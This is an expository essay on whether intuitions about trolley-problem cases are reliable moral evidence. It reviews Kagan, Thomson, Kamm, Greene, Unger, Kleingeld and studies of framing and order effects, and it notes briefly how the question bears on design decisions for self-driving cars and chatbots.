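# Are moral intuitions about abstract imaginary cases reliable evidence for ethical design?

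## Intuitions, imaginary cases and the trolley examples

Moral philosophers often use thought experiments to test claims about right and wrong. They briefly describe an imaginary situation, stipulate the facts, and ask what it would be right to do. The best-known examples involve a runaway trolley, or tram, that will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one. Philosophers treat the answers as evidence about morality, and some designers of self-driving cars and other AI systems have used them as guidance.

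The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes in *Thinking about Cases* (2001) how widely his field relies on intuitions about cases. Philosophers judge a whole theory by its implications in a range of cases. They refine a principle by testing rival wordings on cases that differ only slightly, and they give up a claim when they meet a compelling counterexample. When unsure about a case, they turn to similar ones.

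### What a moral intuition is

Philosophers rely on intuitions in this work, but they define the word in different ways. For Kagan, an intuition is an appearance. An act can seem wrong to someone who declines to believe that it is. Kagan's notes compare this to a straight stick in water, which looks bent even to someone who knows better. A belief can be immediate without being an intuition. Kagan is immediately disposed to believe that Washington is the capital of the United States, but has no intuition about it. He finds it hard to describe what this belief lacks, and Butterfill (2025), in *Kagan on Moral Knowledge*, quotes him admitting the same difficulty in a 2023 book.

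Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman define moral intuitions as "strong, stable, immediate moral beliefs", a definition quoted in *How to Gauge Moral Intuitions?* (Bruder and Tanyi, 2014). People hold such beliefs with confidence, keep them for a long time, and do not reach them through conscious reasoning. On this definition, someone who stops believing that an act is wrong no longer has the intuition, whereas on Kagan's definition the intuition may remain unchanged.

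*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt 2001) defines a moral intuition as a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad and no awareness of weighing evidence or drawing a conclusion. The judgement need not last. The main example used by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt is a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and neither is harmed. Most people condemn the act at once, give reasons that the story has already ruled out, and still condemn it when they have no reasons left. Haidt describes how people judge and leaves open how they ought to judge.

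All three definitions describe intuitions as immediate. Bruder and Tanyi add that an intuition must not rest on a moral theory. This condition matters for evidence because a judgement deduced from a theory cannot then support that theory. An immediate judgement need not be instant. According to *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics*, a person may have to study a complicated case for some time, as one studies a complicated painting, before any spontaneous judgement arises. The speed of a judgement also does not settle whether to trust it. Kauppinen (2012), in *Moral Intuition in Philosophy and Psychology*, points out that the mind's quick, automatic processes include those that cause predictable errors and those that let us understand a sentence in our own language.

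A case intuition is the immediate impression that a particular act, in a described case, is right, wrong or permissible. A general intuition is the immediate impression that a general moral claim is true, for example that hair colour does not affect whether someone may be killed. Philosophers disagree about which kind has authority. Kauppinen recounts that Henry Sidgwick thought only the most fundamental principles could be self-evident, while H. A. Prichard held that we first see what is right in the particular situation.

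A verdict is the judgement that a person settles on about a case, usually based on a case intuition. The verdict can differ from the intuition, and a survey records only the verdict. According to *Motivating the Problem* (2007), a Harvard seminar handout on Kagan's article, Kagan himself raises the difficulty that people who answer a poll may be reporting an intuition or merely a tentative belief. To try to isolate the intuition, Bruder and Tanyi recommend that experimenters impose a tight time limit or a distracting second task.

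### The four cases

Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, traces the first trolley case to a 1967 paper on abortion by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway tram is heading for five workmen, and its driver can only steer it onto a second track, where it will kill one. Foot assumed we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one. She contrasted him with a judge who can save five hostages from rioters only by having an innocent man executed, which would appal most of us.

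The Transplant case later replaced the judge as the usual contrast with the trolley driver. In the version in *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985), a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up, but he declines to be a donor. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name, writes that everybody she asked said that the driver may turn the trolley and that the surgeon may not operate. She was reporting conversations and doesn't say how many people she asked.

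Switch is Thomson's variation on the driver case. The driver has fainted, and a passer-by stands next to a switch that will turn the trolley away from the five and onto a side track, where it will kill one. People usually judge that the passer-by may throw the switch, though some are less comfortable with this than with the driver case.

In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a very large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. His body will stop the trolley, but he will die. The usual verdict is that nobody may push him.

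In each case, the agent's action would kill one person and save five. Yet most people judge the action permissible in the driver's case and Switch, but not in Transplant and Footbridge. The puzzle is to find a difference between the cases that could justify these different verdicts.

### How a verdict counts for or against a principle

Foot's own solution is to rank duties. The duty not to harm people normally outweighs the duty to help them, so killing one person is worse than letting five die, and the surgeon must leave the young man alone. The driver, however, will kill someone whichever way he steers, and killing five people is worse than killing one.

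Switch makes trouble for this. A bystander who leaves the switch alone kills nobody; he lets five people die. If he throws it, he kills one. Thomson's objection has a simple form:

1. If killing one is always worse than letting five die, the bystander may not turn the trolley.
2. The bystander may turn the trolley.
3. So killing one is not always worse than letting five die.

The argument is no stronger than its second premise, the verdict about the case. Someone who feels surer of Foot's principle than of the verdict can instead conclude that the bystander must not turn the trolley. A verdict that agrees with a principle is weaker evidence for it than a conflicting verdict is against it, since several rival principles may imply the same answer.

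Philosophers test rival explanations of an intuition with cases on which the explanations disagree. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, compares these cases to scientific experiments and defends their artificiality on that ground. Some people have proposed, for instance, that pushing the man in Footbridge is wrong only because it involves close physical contact. Kamm answers with a driver who can stop his trolley only by pressing a button that makes a device topple the man from the bridge. Toppling him seems to her as impermissible as killing in Transplant, so she rejects the proposal. Her result depends on readers sharing her intuition when they consider the case.

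Thomson examined another explanation, that the surgeon uses the young man as a means while the bystander does not use the workman. She suggested that an agent uses one person to save five only if the agent could not have saved them had that person ceased to exist just beforehand. The surgeon could not save his patients without the young man, but the bystander could easily save the five by turning the trolley onto an empty side track. Thomson then imagined a side track that loops round to rejoin the main one behind the five. Now only the body of the man on the side track stops the trolley from coming back at them, so by her test the bystander uses him. She concluded that the bystander may still turn the trolley, because an extra bit of track could not make a major moral difference, although she knew that some people feel more discomfort about the loop. Her conclusion depended at least as much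 on this general intuition about track as on any impression of the case. Kagan goes further and suspects that trolley intuitions in general depend on factors with no moral importance.

The standard answer to a conflict between a principle and a verdict comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. He proposed adjusting principles and verdicts to each other until they fit together, a method he called reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

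Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, starts from the principle that it is always wrong to lie. Suppose a woman who accepts this principle imagines a killer at her door asking where her friend is hiding, and judges that she may lie to him. She can weaken the principle to permit lies that prevent serious harm. If she then imagines a doctor who hides a fatal diagnosis to spare a patient distress, and judges that lie wrong, she has to narrow the exception, perhaps to lies told to the person who threatens the harm. Alternatively, she can keep the strict principle and give up her judgment about the killer.

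Kamm reports that in 2008 Thomson withdrew her verdict on Switch, her own most famous case. One of Thomson's arguments begins with a bystander who could also turn the trolley onto himself. She holds that someone who wants to do a good deed, and can bear the sacrifice it requires, may not make someone else bear it instead. Since morality does not require the bystander to die either, he may let the five die. Thomson came to think that the ordinary bystander, who cannot turn the trolley onto himself, may not turn it onto the one person either. Kamm disputes this. If an argument can lead a philosopher to give up a verdict she had treated as fixed for decades, such verdicts are weaker evidence than recorded laboratory observations.

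Rawls admitted only considered judgements to the process, meaning those people make when they are well informed, calm, and have nothing to gain or lose. Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, stresses that these are very different from gut reactions, and adds that people can revise a judgement when they learn where it came from. He imagines feeling uneasy on hearing that someone "often" gives to charity, and then learning that psychologists had hypnotised him to feel disgust at the word "often", in which case a sensible person would drop the judgement.

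### Reliability, and the missing answer sheet

A person can reach equilibrium and still be badly wrong, because consistent moral views can all be mistaken. A way of judging provides evidence only if it is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true answers over a stated range of cases. A thermometer that is accurate in a sickroom may be useless in a kiln, and moral intuitions may likewise be reliable only about the kinds of situation we have had practice with. Steady or widely shared answers are not necessarily reliable, since a whole population could give the same answer to Footbridge every year and be mistaken each time. *Motivating the Problem* presents Alvin Goldman and Joel Pust's view that a kind of mental state counts as a basic source of evidence only if it reliably indicates the truth in favourable circumstances.

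There is no agreed list of moral answers against which to check intuitions about Footbridge. Some intuitions outside morality can be checked against an independent standard. For example, when told only that Lenman belongs to a ramblers' association, many people think it more probable that he is a philosopher who goes for regular country walks than that he is a philosopher. Probability theory shows that they are wrong, because two things together can never be more probable than either of them alone.

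In 1998 the philosopher Robert Cummins made a general argument against relying on intuition in philosophy. Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* sets out this argument and opposes it. People who doubted what Galileo saw through his telescope could ask him to point it at something whose size, shape and distance they already knew. Cummins argued that to test intuitions in the same way, we would need a way to know the answers without relying on intuition. A fully worked-out theory might provide one, but anyone who had such a theory would no longer need intuitions.

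Moral philosophy currently has no theory well enough established to overrule common-sense intuitions. *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics* contrasts it with physics, whose best theories can justify rejecting common sense because they enable prediction and control. Philosophers have not even agreed on what would justify a moral theory. Everyday life does not reliably reveal moral mistakes either. Kauppinen observes that a nurse who misjudges a sick infant sees the child's temperature fail to return to normal, but someone who wrongly breaks a promise receives no dependable signal of the mistake.

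Irikefe replies that Cummins sets a standard that even eyesight would fail. An eye specialist tests a patient's vision by relying on her own, which someone else must have tested, and eventually the chain reaches eyes that nobody has tested. Brian Weatherson had suggested that perception has an advantage over intuition because sight and touch can check each other, whereas intuition does not divide into separate senses. Irikefe answers that touch needs testing as much as sight does.

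This reply succeeds against the demand for a perfect standard, but Weatherson's point still has some force. A shared fault is an unlikely explanation when two instruments that work on different principles agree, but it is much harder to rule out when two people with similar minds and upbringings agree about Footbridge. The lack of an independent list of correct answers therefore leaves the reliability of case intuitions unproved, but it doesn't show that they are unreliable. We can still find errors without such a list, because if a person gives opposite verdicts on the same facts on two occasions, at least one of the verdicts is false.

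### Design decisions

In each trolley case, one person makes one choice. Kamm quotes an example from Thomson with the same structure, in which a driver's brakes have failed and five people are in the street ahead. He can go straight on and kill the five, steer right and kill one person, or steer left and kill himself. He knows what the outcome of each option will be.

An engineer who programs a self-driving car makes a design decision, a choice made in advance about how a machine will act in many situations. She might have to decide how readily the car brakes hard when its sensors detect a shape that could be a pedestrian. A sensitive setting will spare some pedestrians but cause some rear-end collisions when the shape is a plastic bag. Her decision differs from a trolley case because she does not know who will be on the road, the same setting runs in every car of that model, and she can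 change it once the crash records come in. Sven Nyholm, whose work on self-driving cars Lillehammer summarises, thinks that trolley cases can help with such decisions, partly because spelling out these differences makes it clearer what matters in the ethics of the cars.

A company that runs a chatbot faces the same kind of choice when it decides how the chatbot will respond to people who ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. A pharmacist can look at the customer and ask why he wants to know. The company has to set a policy for everyone who asks, including a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets and a person who is thinking of suicide.

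## Kagan's worry that trolley intuitions follow morally irrelevant factors

Kagan has raised two doubts about case intuitions, and a reader can accept either one and reject the other. In *Thinking about Cases*, he asks what entitles philosophers to treat case intuitions throughout ethics the way scientists treat observations. In "Solving the Trolley Problem" (2016), he considers only trolley cases, and suspects that no acceptable principle matches our verdicts about them.

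### Case intuitions as observations

*Motivating the Problem* sets out Kagan's comparison between moral intuitions about cases and scientific observations. A chemist who sees the liquid in a test tube turn red has a reason to give up a theory on which it should have stayed clear. Philosophers treat the intuition that the surgeon in Transplant must not operate much as the chemist treats that observation. Observations and case intuitions are both immediate. People may reject any one of them, but it would be odd to give them no weight at all. When an observation or intuition conflicts with a general theory, people usually change the theory. Thomson called our moral views about examples and stories "the data for moral theorizing".

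Kagan thinks this comparison is the closest philosophers usually come to justifying their practice. A more modest justification would be that we may rely on any belief we hold confidently, including case intuitions. But that would give case intuitions no more authority than general intuitions held with equal confidence, and philosophers usually give case intuitions more.

The comparison with observation is hard to defend on reliability. Kagan gives two reasons for trusting observation. First, we are strongly inclined to believe what we observe, so we may go on believing it until something counts against it. Second, we can build a theory of the physical world that explains most of our observations and dismisses only some as errors. Case intuitions have the first kind of support, but to gain the second they would need a moral theory that explains why the features that trigger them matter. A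 table recording that people approve of turning trolleys and disapprove of pushing men would organise the intuitions without explaining the moral difference between turning and pushing.

Kagan had argued in *The Limits of Morality* (1989) that no plausible theory can support all, or even most, of our case intuitions in this way. He therefore concludes that we have positive reason to think these intuitions are unreliable. Kagan defends consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, and philosophers who think a rival theory explains why the surgeon may not kill will reject his premise. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* also objects that consequentialists such as Kagan make an undefended assumption of their own about the role of intuitions.

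Intuitions also differ from observations in that we observe particular things but have intuitions about both cases and general principles. Philosophers need to explain why the intuitions about cases should usually take priority. Kagan adds that even an intuition about a case concerns something general. Footbridge is a short description that countless possible events would fit, so a person who judges it wrong to push is judging a type of act. The handout notes that this is harder to maintain about someone who is watching a real event.

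Kagan also believes that people disagree widely about cases, and that their answers fall into distinct patterns. In a note, Kagan explains that colour-blindness is a poor comparison for one side to use in dismissing the other, because each side may miss features that the other finds intuitively important. It is as if several groups each claimed to see colours invisible to the rest. Someone who thinks that moral claims merely express emotions might expect no difficulty here, since emotions vary from person to person. In another note, Kagan says that even this person should be troubled by how easily trolley cases provoke strong reactions, and by how drastically minor changes alter them.

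Kagan concludes that we all have to accept an error theory, on which at least many of our case intuitions are mistaken. He leaves open which ones are mistaken and why, and he is sceptical of radical versions that dismiss most or all moral intuitions. McBain (2004), in *On Skepticism about Case-Specific Intuitions*, replies that Kagan's arguments from the failed comparison with observation, from disagreement and from kinds of cases all rest on a mistake about either what intuitions are or how far the comparison was meant to go. McBain takes Kagan to hold that most moral intuitions are mistaken, but according to the handout, Kagan claims only that at least many are. Even if McBain's reply vindicated most of our intuitions, the trolley intuitions could still be mistaken.

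Kagan's later book *Answering Moral Skepticism* (2023) defends the possibility of moral knowledge and gives intuitions a central role in it. The lecture slides *Questions for Discussion* collect the main passages. According to Kagan, if an act seems wrong to someone, she is justified in believing that it is wrong unless she finds a reason to reject that belief. She can confirm the intuition by checking whether it fits her other intuitions. Kagan suggests disregarding or discounting intuitions that people disagree about and relying on those that are widely shared. He expects evolution to have favoured a faculty that gets at least some basic moral truths right, although he suspects that some intuitions about sex reflect our origins as primates and deserve less trust.

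According to the slides, Kagan in 2001 required a theory that explained the moral facts behind our intuitions, and in 2023 he seems to require less, though he may not see the two positions as different. On the later view, an intuition about a case counts as evidence until something defeats it. Kagan therefore needs a reason to set aside trolley intuitions that does not apply to moral intuitions in general.

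### The trolley paradox

Kagan gives such a reason in his 2016 commentary on Kamm's lectures, which she published with her replies in *The Trolley Problem Mysteries*. He suspects that any principle that matches our intuitions about the whole range of trolley cases would be messy and "full of distinctions that strike us as morally irrelevant". If so, we could not fit those intuitions into any wider moral outlook that we ought to accept.

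The difficulty takes the form of a paradox, a set of claims that each seem true but together lead to a contradiction:

1. In Switch and cases like it, the agent may kill one person to save five.
2. In Footbridge and cases like it, the agent may not kill one person to save five.
3. So the two groups of cases differ in what the agent may do.
4. The two groups do not differ in any morally relevant way.
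5. If two groups of cases do not differ in any morally relevant way, they do not differ in what the agent may do.
6. So the two groups do not differ in what the agent may do.

Claims 3 and 6 contradict each other. Claims 1 and 2 rest on intuitions about particular cases. Claim 4 rests on a more general impression that each case sets one death against five and that the remaining details are too slight to matter. Claim 5 is very hard to deny, because it requires only that a moral difference have a basis in the facts.

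An optimistic solution rejects claim 4. Its defender has to find the principle that our verdicts follow and then show that this principle is plausible apart from its fit with the verdicts. If researchers discovered that people approve of turning the trolley only when the person on the side track has red hair, they would have found the principle behind the verdicts, but nobody would accept it as a moral truth.

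The pessimistic solution keeps claim 4 and discards the case intuitions behind claims 1 and 2, which leaves claim 3 without support. Pushing the man and turning the trolley may both still be wrong, but our immediate impressions of the two cases no longer show whether they are. Other philosophers give up only one verdict. Greene, whose experiments appear below, dismisses the intuition about Footbridge, while Thomson eventually withdrew her verdict on Switch.

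A pessimist can also admit that the intuitions will persist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kagan's 1989 suggestion that some moral intuitions may resemble optical illusions.

### Pushing, trapdoors and extra options

If apparently trivial details change people's verdicts, the pessimistic solution becomes more plausible. The psychologist Joshua Greene varied how the man in Footbridge reaches the track. Most people say that pushing him is impermissible, but a majority say that the agent may use a switch to drop him through a trapdoor onto the track. In both versions the agent deliberately uses the man's body to stop the trolley.

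Greene and his colleagues proposed in 2009 that people object especially to intentional harm when the agent's own muscles supply the force that strikes the victim. They called this personal force. Few people would say, on reflection, that using one's muscles makes a killing worse. If the proposal is correct, the difference between the two verdicts depends on a morally irrelevant factor.

The experiment leaves other explanations open. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, points out that many of the cases Greene's team compared differ in several ways at once. The team also did not test obvious counterexamples, such as forcing the man off the bridge with a knife or tricking him into stepping backwards. Some participants did not assume that killing the one was certain to save the five, and they were more likely to condemn the act. Berker suspects that people also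 make different assumptions about whether the man would resist and endanger the person pushing him. The chance of success and the danger of a struggle are morally relevant, so if people imagine that pushing the man is riskier than using a trapdoor, part of the gap between the verdicts may be reasonable.

Kamm's intuition, by contrast, is that a driver may not topple the man even by pressing a button. The driver in her case would otherwise kill the five himself, which should make killing one easier to justify, yet she rejects what most of Greene's respondents accepted in a similar case. No principle can match both her verdicts and theirs, so anyone looking for the principle behind "our" intuitions first has to decide whose intuitions to include.

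The philosopher Peter Unger found another way to change verdicts. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), he added choices to a trolley case. A trolley is heading for six people, and the agent can:

1. do nothing, and let the six die;
2. turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill three people;
3. send a second trolley into its path, which will kill the two people on board;
4. use a remote control to send a large man on motorised roller skates into its path, which will kill him.

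Unger reported that most people find the fourth option at least permissible. When he removed the second and third options, most people said that the agent must let the six die rather than use the large man. Everyone agreed that the middle options should make no difference to whether the agent may use him.

Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, repeated the exercise with several of his classes. He sent a random half of each class out of the room and gave the rest all four options. Of those who stayed, 75 to 85 per cent said the agent may use the man on skates. He then brought in the other half and gave them only the first and last options. In all but one class, 65 to 75 per cent of them said the agent must do nothing. In the remaining class, a slight majority approved of using the man. Every student in both halves said the middle options make no moral difference.

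Norcross polled his students informally and does not say how many there were. The polls are still instructive because the students judged the factor that varied to be irrelevant. Each student could be consistent, but the two halves of a class reached opposite majorities because of a difference that both halves dismissed, so at least one majority was mistaken. Norcross mentions that reversing the order of Switch and Transplant also shifts his students' answers, a type of framing effect that psychologists have studied more formally.

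The polls do not show which majority was mistaken. Norcross thinks the agent may use the man in either version. Someone who disagrees could say that a list full of deaths makes one more killing look ordinary, so people overlook what is wrong with it. Nye (2014), in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, regards this as a real problem for Unger, because multiple options may hide a factor's importance as well as expose its unimportance. Extra options can even be morally relevant. If the agent could permissibly let someone die under one option, harming that same person under another may be easier to justify. Unger avoids this complication by having different people die under each option.

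Unger also proposed that people accept turning the trolley because they mentally group the person on the side track with the five, as people who all share a trolley problem, and so pay little attention to the fact that he would otherwise have been safe. *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics* calls explanations of this sort "devastating" for the view that case intuitions are the test of a sound moral theory. Nye observes that Unger thought the grouping improved our judgement but did not argue for this. If the grouping distorts our judgement instead, our acceptance of turning the trolley is the verdict we should doubt.

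### Judging a factor irrelevant

Every argument so far depends on the assumption that some factor does not matter morally. Berker raises this point against Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer. Greene's brain scans suggested that emotional processes produce the verdict against pushing, and that slower reasoning produces verdicts in favour of saving the greater number. Greene and Singer argued that the emotional processes respond to whether harm is "up close and personal", that this is morally irrelevant, and that we should therefore distrust the resulting verdicts.

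Berker replies that we rely on a moral intuition when we call a factor morally irrelevant. Brain scans can't show that the factor is irrelevant, and once we accept that it is, they add nothing to the argument. If people condemned pushing someone only because it happens up close, we would have the same reason to distrust their judgment whichever part of the brain was active.

Berker also doubts that anyone has correctly identified the factor that trolley intuitions follow. Greene's early description of "personal" harm resembled a solution that Thomson proposed in 1985, to which Kamm had already found a counterexample. How irrelevant a factor seems also depends on how it is described. Greene described the same group of cases both in terms of physical closeness and in terms of whether the agent creates a new threat that seriously injures someone. It's easy to agree that closeness is morally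 irrelevant, but much less obvious that creating such a threat is. Until we know what people are responding to, we can't be sure we would judge it irrelevant.

Either side can accuse the other of misjudging which factors are morally relevant. A critic of consequentialism can say that people who approve of pushing the man overlook a relevant fact, such as that he is a separate person and the survival of others does not make up for his loss. Berker concludes that Greene and Singer have returned to the old dispute between consequentialists and their opponents.

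These objections affect Kagan less than they affect Greene and Singer. He does not use brain scans, and a pessimist can openly admit to relying on general intuitions about what matters. Using general intuitions to challenge intuitions about cases is not circular, but the pessimist still needs a reason to prefer the general ones and a reason to expect that the unknown factor will prove irrelevant.

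Nye tries to meet both needs by going from Switch to Transplant in eleven small steps. He starts from a survey by John Mikhail in which 90 per cent of people accepted turning the trolley and 92 per cent rejected the transplant. In Nye's first step, pulling the switch removes a section of track, so the trolley swerves harmlessly away from the five. The same section then connects a second trolley to a track where it kills one child. In the next step, one button moves two different sections of track, one to save the five and the other to connect the second trolley. Nye imagines someone warning an agent that a different section will now connect the second trolley. It would be absurd for the agent to change her mind about saving the five because of this.

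Each of the eleven steps might contribute a small part of a large moral difference. To test this, Nye asks at each step whether the change could justify an additional one-in-eleven risk of killing someone. He thinks it never could, and concludes that Switch and Transplant are morally equivalent.

Nye's method relies on general intuitions, but he asks us to spell out exactly what a factor is, and to imagine treating it as important everywhere, before deciding whether it matters. The instruction to look after one's own kind, for example, may sound plausible until someone explains that "one's own kind" means people with the same skin colour and ancestry. This method is a reasonable answer to Berker's point about descriptions. But Nye's argument still depends on readers agreeing with him at all eleven steps, and a philosopher who thinks that diverting an existing threat is special will reject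 an early one. Readers who accept the equivalence must still decide which verdict to abandon. Nye leans towards the conclusion that turning the trolley is wrong too.

### Searching for a principle

In *The armchair and the trolley*, Kahane (2013) noted that philosophers had failed for more than forty years to identify the principle behind trolley intuitions. They had tried the distinction between killing and letting die, and the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intending a death as a means but sometimes allows causing one as a foreseen side effect. Berker observes that for nearly every proposal, someone has devised a trolley case in which it gives the wrong answer.

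The long search for a principle supports Kagan's suspicion but does not establish it. People might follow a moral rule that no one has yet stated, just as native speakers follow rules of grammar that linguists have not yet managed to state. But many rules of grammar are arbitrary, and a hidden moral rule could be too. The trapdoor result makes this more likely, since it's hard to imagine a difference between the trapdoor and the push that we would recognise as morally important.

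Kamm thinks the search should continue. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), she advises philosophers to collect as many of their own judgements about cases as they need, and not to dismiss a judgement as an error because it conflicts with a simple principle. They should assume that some principle accounts for all the judgements and be prepared to find it surprising. Kamm prefers this method to surveys because she thinks one person achieves more by analysing the grounds of her own judgements. Her assumption that there is such a principle is partly a claim about psychology, and Kahane argues that the search for implicit principles rests on claims of this kind. If several unrelated mental processes produce the judgements, there may be no single principle to find.

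Kamm thinks a principle must fit our intuitions and also express a plausible value, or a plausible conception of persons and the relations between them. This is the second requirement for an optimistic solution, so Kagan agrees that a principle must meet it, but he and Kamm disagree about whether any can.

Kamm's own proposal shows how difficult the test is. She rejects the doctrine of double effect partly because of a case in which the driver can stop the trolley only by setting off a bomb, a piece of which will kill a bystander. His death is a side effect, yet she finds setting off the bomb impermissible. Her principle concerns how the good and the harm come about. In Switch, the five's safety consists in the trolley's movement away from them, rather than being a further effect of it, and the same movement leads to the death of the one. The bomb, by contrast, is a cause of the rescue and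 also kills the bystander. Kamm thinks such distinctions express the inviolability of persons, the idea that there are limits on what others may do to someone for a greater good.

Norcross finds Kamm's principles extraordinarily complicated, and her distinctions between causes too obscure to matter morally. He says he tried many of her judgements on students, colleagues, friends and family, and found nobody who shared them. Kamm (2008) reports the complaint that her method is "Ptolemaic". The astronomer Ptolemy kept the Earth at the centre of the universe by having the planets move in circles upon circles, and his critics objected that enough circles can fit almost any observations.

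One of Kamm's additional distinctions concerns Thomson's looped track, where the rescue depends on the man's body. Kamm holds that a bystander may turn the trolley *because* it will hit the man without turning it *in order to* hit him. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2008) argues that this distinction does not seem to apply to the case, and questions whether it would matter morally if it did. As Kagan predicted, the principle comes closer to our intuitive verdicts by adding distinctions whose importance is hard to see.

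Kleingeld (2020) makes a simpler proposal in *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, drawing on Immanuel Kant's prohibition on using people merely as means. She says an agent uses someone merely as a means if they use that person to achieve their ends without making it a matter of principle to do so only with that person's actual consent. The rule that medical researchers need their subjects' consent reflects the same idea.

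Kleingeld judges whether an agent is using someone by the agent's reasoning. In Switch, the bystander turns the trolley because fewer people will die on the other track, and her plan does not depend on the man there. In Footbridge, the agent pushes the man because his body will stop the trolley. He has not consented, so the agent uses him merely as a means.

Kleingeld argues that whether someone who turns the trolley onto the looped track uses the man there merely as a means depends on their reasoning. She imagines an agent called Tili, who does use him this way, because she turns the trolley so that his body will stop it. Tili would also push the man in Footbridge. Another agent, Manuela, refuses to use anyone without their consent. She turns the trolley because one person will die on that side instead of five. She knows that the man's body will stop it, but that is not why she chooses the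 track. Kleingeld thinks her account is more plausible because it explains why philosophers disagree so much about the loop.

Kleingeld's proposal does well on the part of the test where Kamm's is weak. Many people already believe that using others without their consent is wrong, and they can state that belief without mentioning trolleys. Kleingeld does not argue for this prohibition, and she does not claim to show that turning the trolley is permissible, since an act can be wrong for other reasons.

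Kleingeld's principle does not fit every verdict. It forbids dropping the man through a trapdoor as well as pushing him, because both acts use his body in the same way without his consent. Most of Greene's respondents approved of the trapdoor. Someone who accepts Kleingeld's solution can therefore keep the usual verdict on Footbridge, but has to treat the majority's verdict on the trapdoor as a mistake. Kagan was suspicious of principles that match our intuitions across the whole range of trolley cases, and Kleingeld's principle is plausible partly because it is not meant to match them all.

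## The influence of wording, order and training on verdicts

Kagan's case against trolley intuitions relies on the judgement that some feature of the cases, such as pushing a man instead of dropping him through a trapdoor, makes no moral difference. Philosophers dispute such judgements. They have much less reason to dispute that a case's wording and the order in which cases appear are morally irrelevant, because neither is part of what the agent does. If someone would call turning the trolley permissible before reading about Footbridge but wrong afterwards, at least one of those verdicts is false on any moral theory.

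Framing effects can reveal errors in moral verdicts without relying on a contested moral premise, although they don't show which verdict is wrong. This works only if both presentations give people the same facts, and critics have questioned whether several of the experiments did.

### Saving five or killing one

In 1993 the psychologists Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill, with a colleague, tested two wordings of a trolley case on groups of 361 and 60 people. Half of each group read that throwing the switch would result in the death of the one person on the side track, and doing nothing would result in the death of the five people on the main track. The other half read that throwing the switch would result in the five being saved, and doing nothing would result in the one being saved. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of such experiments, reports that wording had large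 effects in both groups. In 1996 Petrinovich and O'Neill found that more people agreed to act when the wording described people being saved.

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, points out that everyone in the 1996 experiment knew the action would leave five people alive and one dead. But each wording mentions a different consequence of the same act, so the effect may come from which consequence readers focus on.

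Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had used a stricter pair of descriptions in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In this version, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. When other people read that 400 would die under that programme, only 22 per cent chose it.

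*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this general type, with 49,564 participants. When different people read the positive and negative wordings, their answers differed on average by 0.50 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by convention. However, the published results looked skewed, because small experiments with weak effects were scarce and many results fell right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. After estimating the missing results, McDonald and colleagues reduced the figure to 0.22, a small effect. About 85 per cent of the effects they analysed came from the disease problem or variants of it, so their average is only a rough guide to trolley cases.

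### Which case comes first

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented familiar moral cases in different orders to 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities. The order affected all three groups to a similar degree. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, reports that 54 per cent of the philosophers rated the killings in Switch and Footbridge as equally bad when Switch came first, compared with 73 per cent when Footbridge came first. He objects that the participants rated how bad each act was, whereas philosophers want to know whether it is permissible. Someone can think two acts equally impermissible and still consider one worse.

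Order mainly affects judgments of Switch, the case in which someone turns the trolley. In the second experiment of *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), participants rated actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Turning the trolley averaged 3.2 when judged first and 4.2 when judged second, which moved it from the good side of the scale to the bad side. Pushing the man moved only from 5.5 to 5.2.

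Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggested in 2012 that people judge the first case intuitively and then reason their way to a consistent verdict on the second. On this account, the intuition about Switch gives way because it is weaker than the one about Footbridge. If this is correct, some people who say that turning the trolley is wrong may still have the impression that it is permissible.

Verdicts on Footbridge can change much more when people first read a different kind of case. In *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020) tested Unger's claim that extra options make people more willing to sacrifice the large man. They gave professional ethicists an ordinary Footbridge case, with nine people on the track, and a version with six options, one of which was dropping two people through a trapdoor. In the ordinary case, 32 per cent of the ethicists who read it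 first accepted pushing the man, compared with 55 per cent of those who read the six-option case first.

This result is clearer evidence of error than Norcross's polls, which gave the two halves of a class different options. Both groups of ethicists judged the same Footbridge case, and only what they had read beforehand differed.

### Philosophers as expert judges

Many philosophers expected their training to protect them from the effects of wording and order. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) write in *Moral Intuitions: Are Philosophers Experts?* that this defence requires philosophers' intuitions to differ from other people's and to be less susceptible to irrelevant factors.

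In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested order effects under conditions that should have favoured expertise. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, and used cases that most philosophers would recognise. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, but the order of the cases affected their verdicts just as much.

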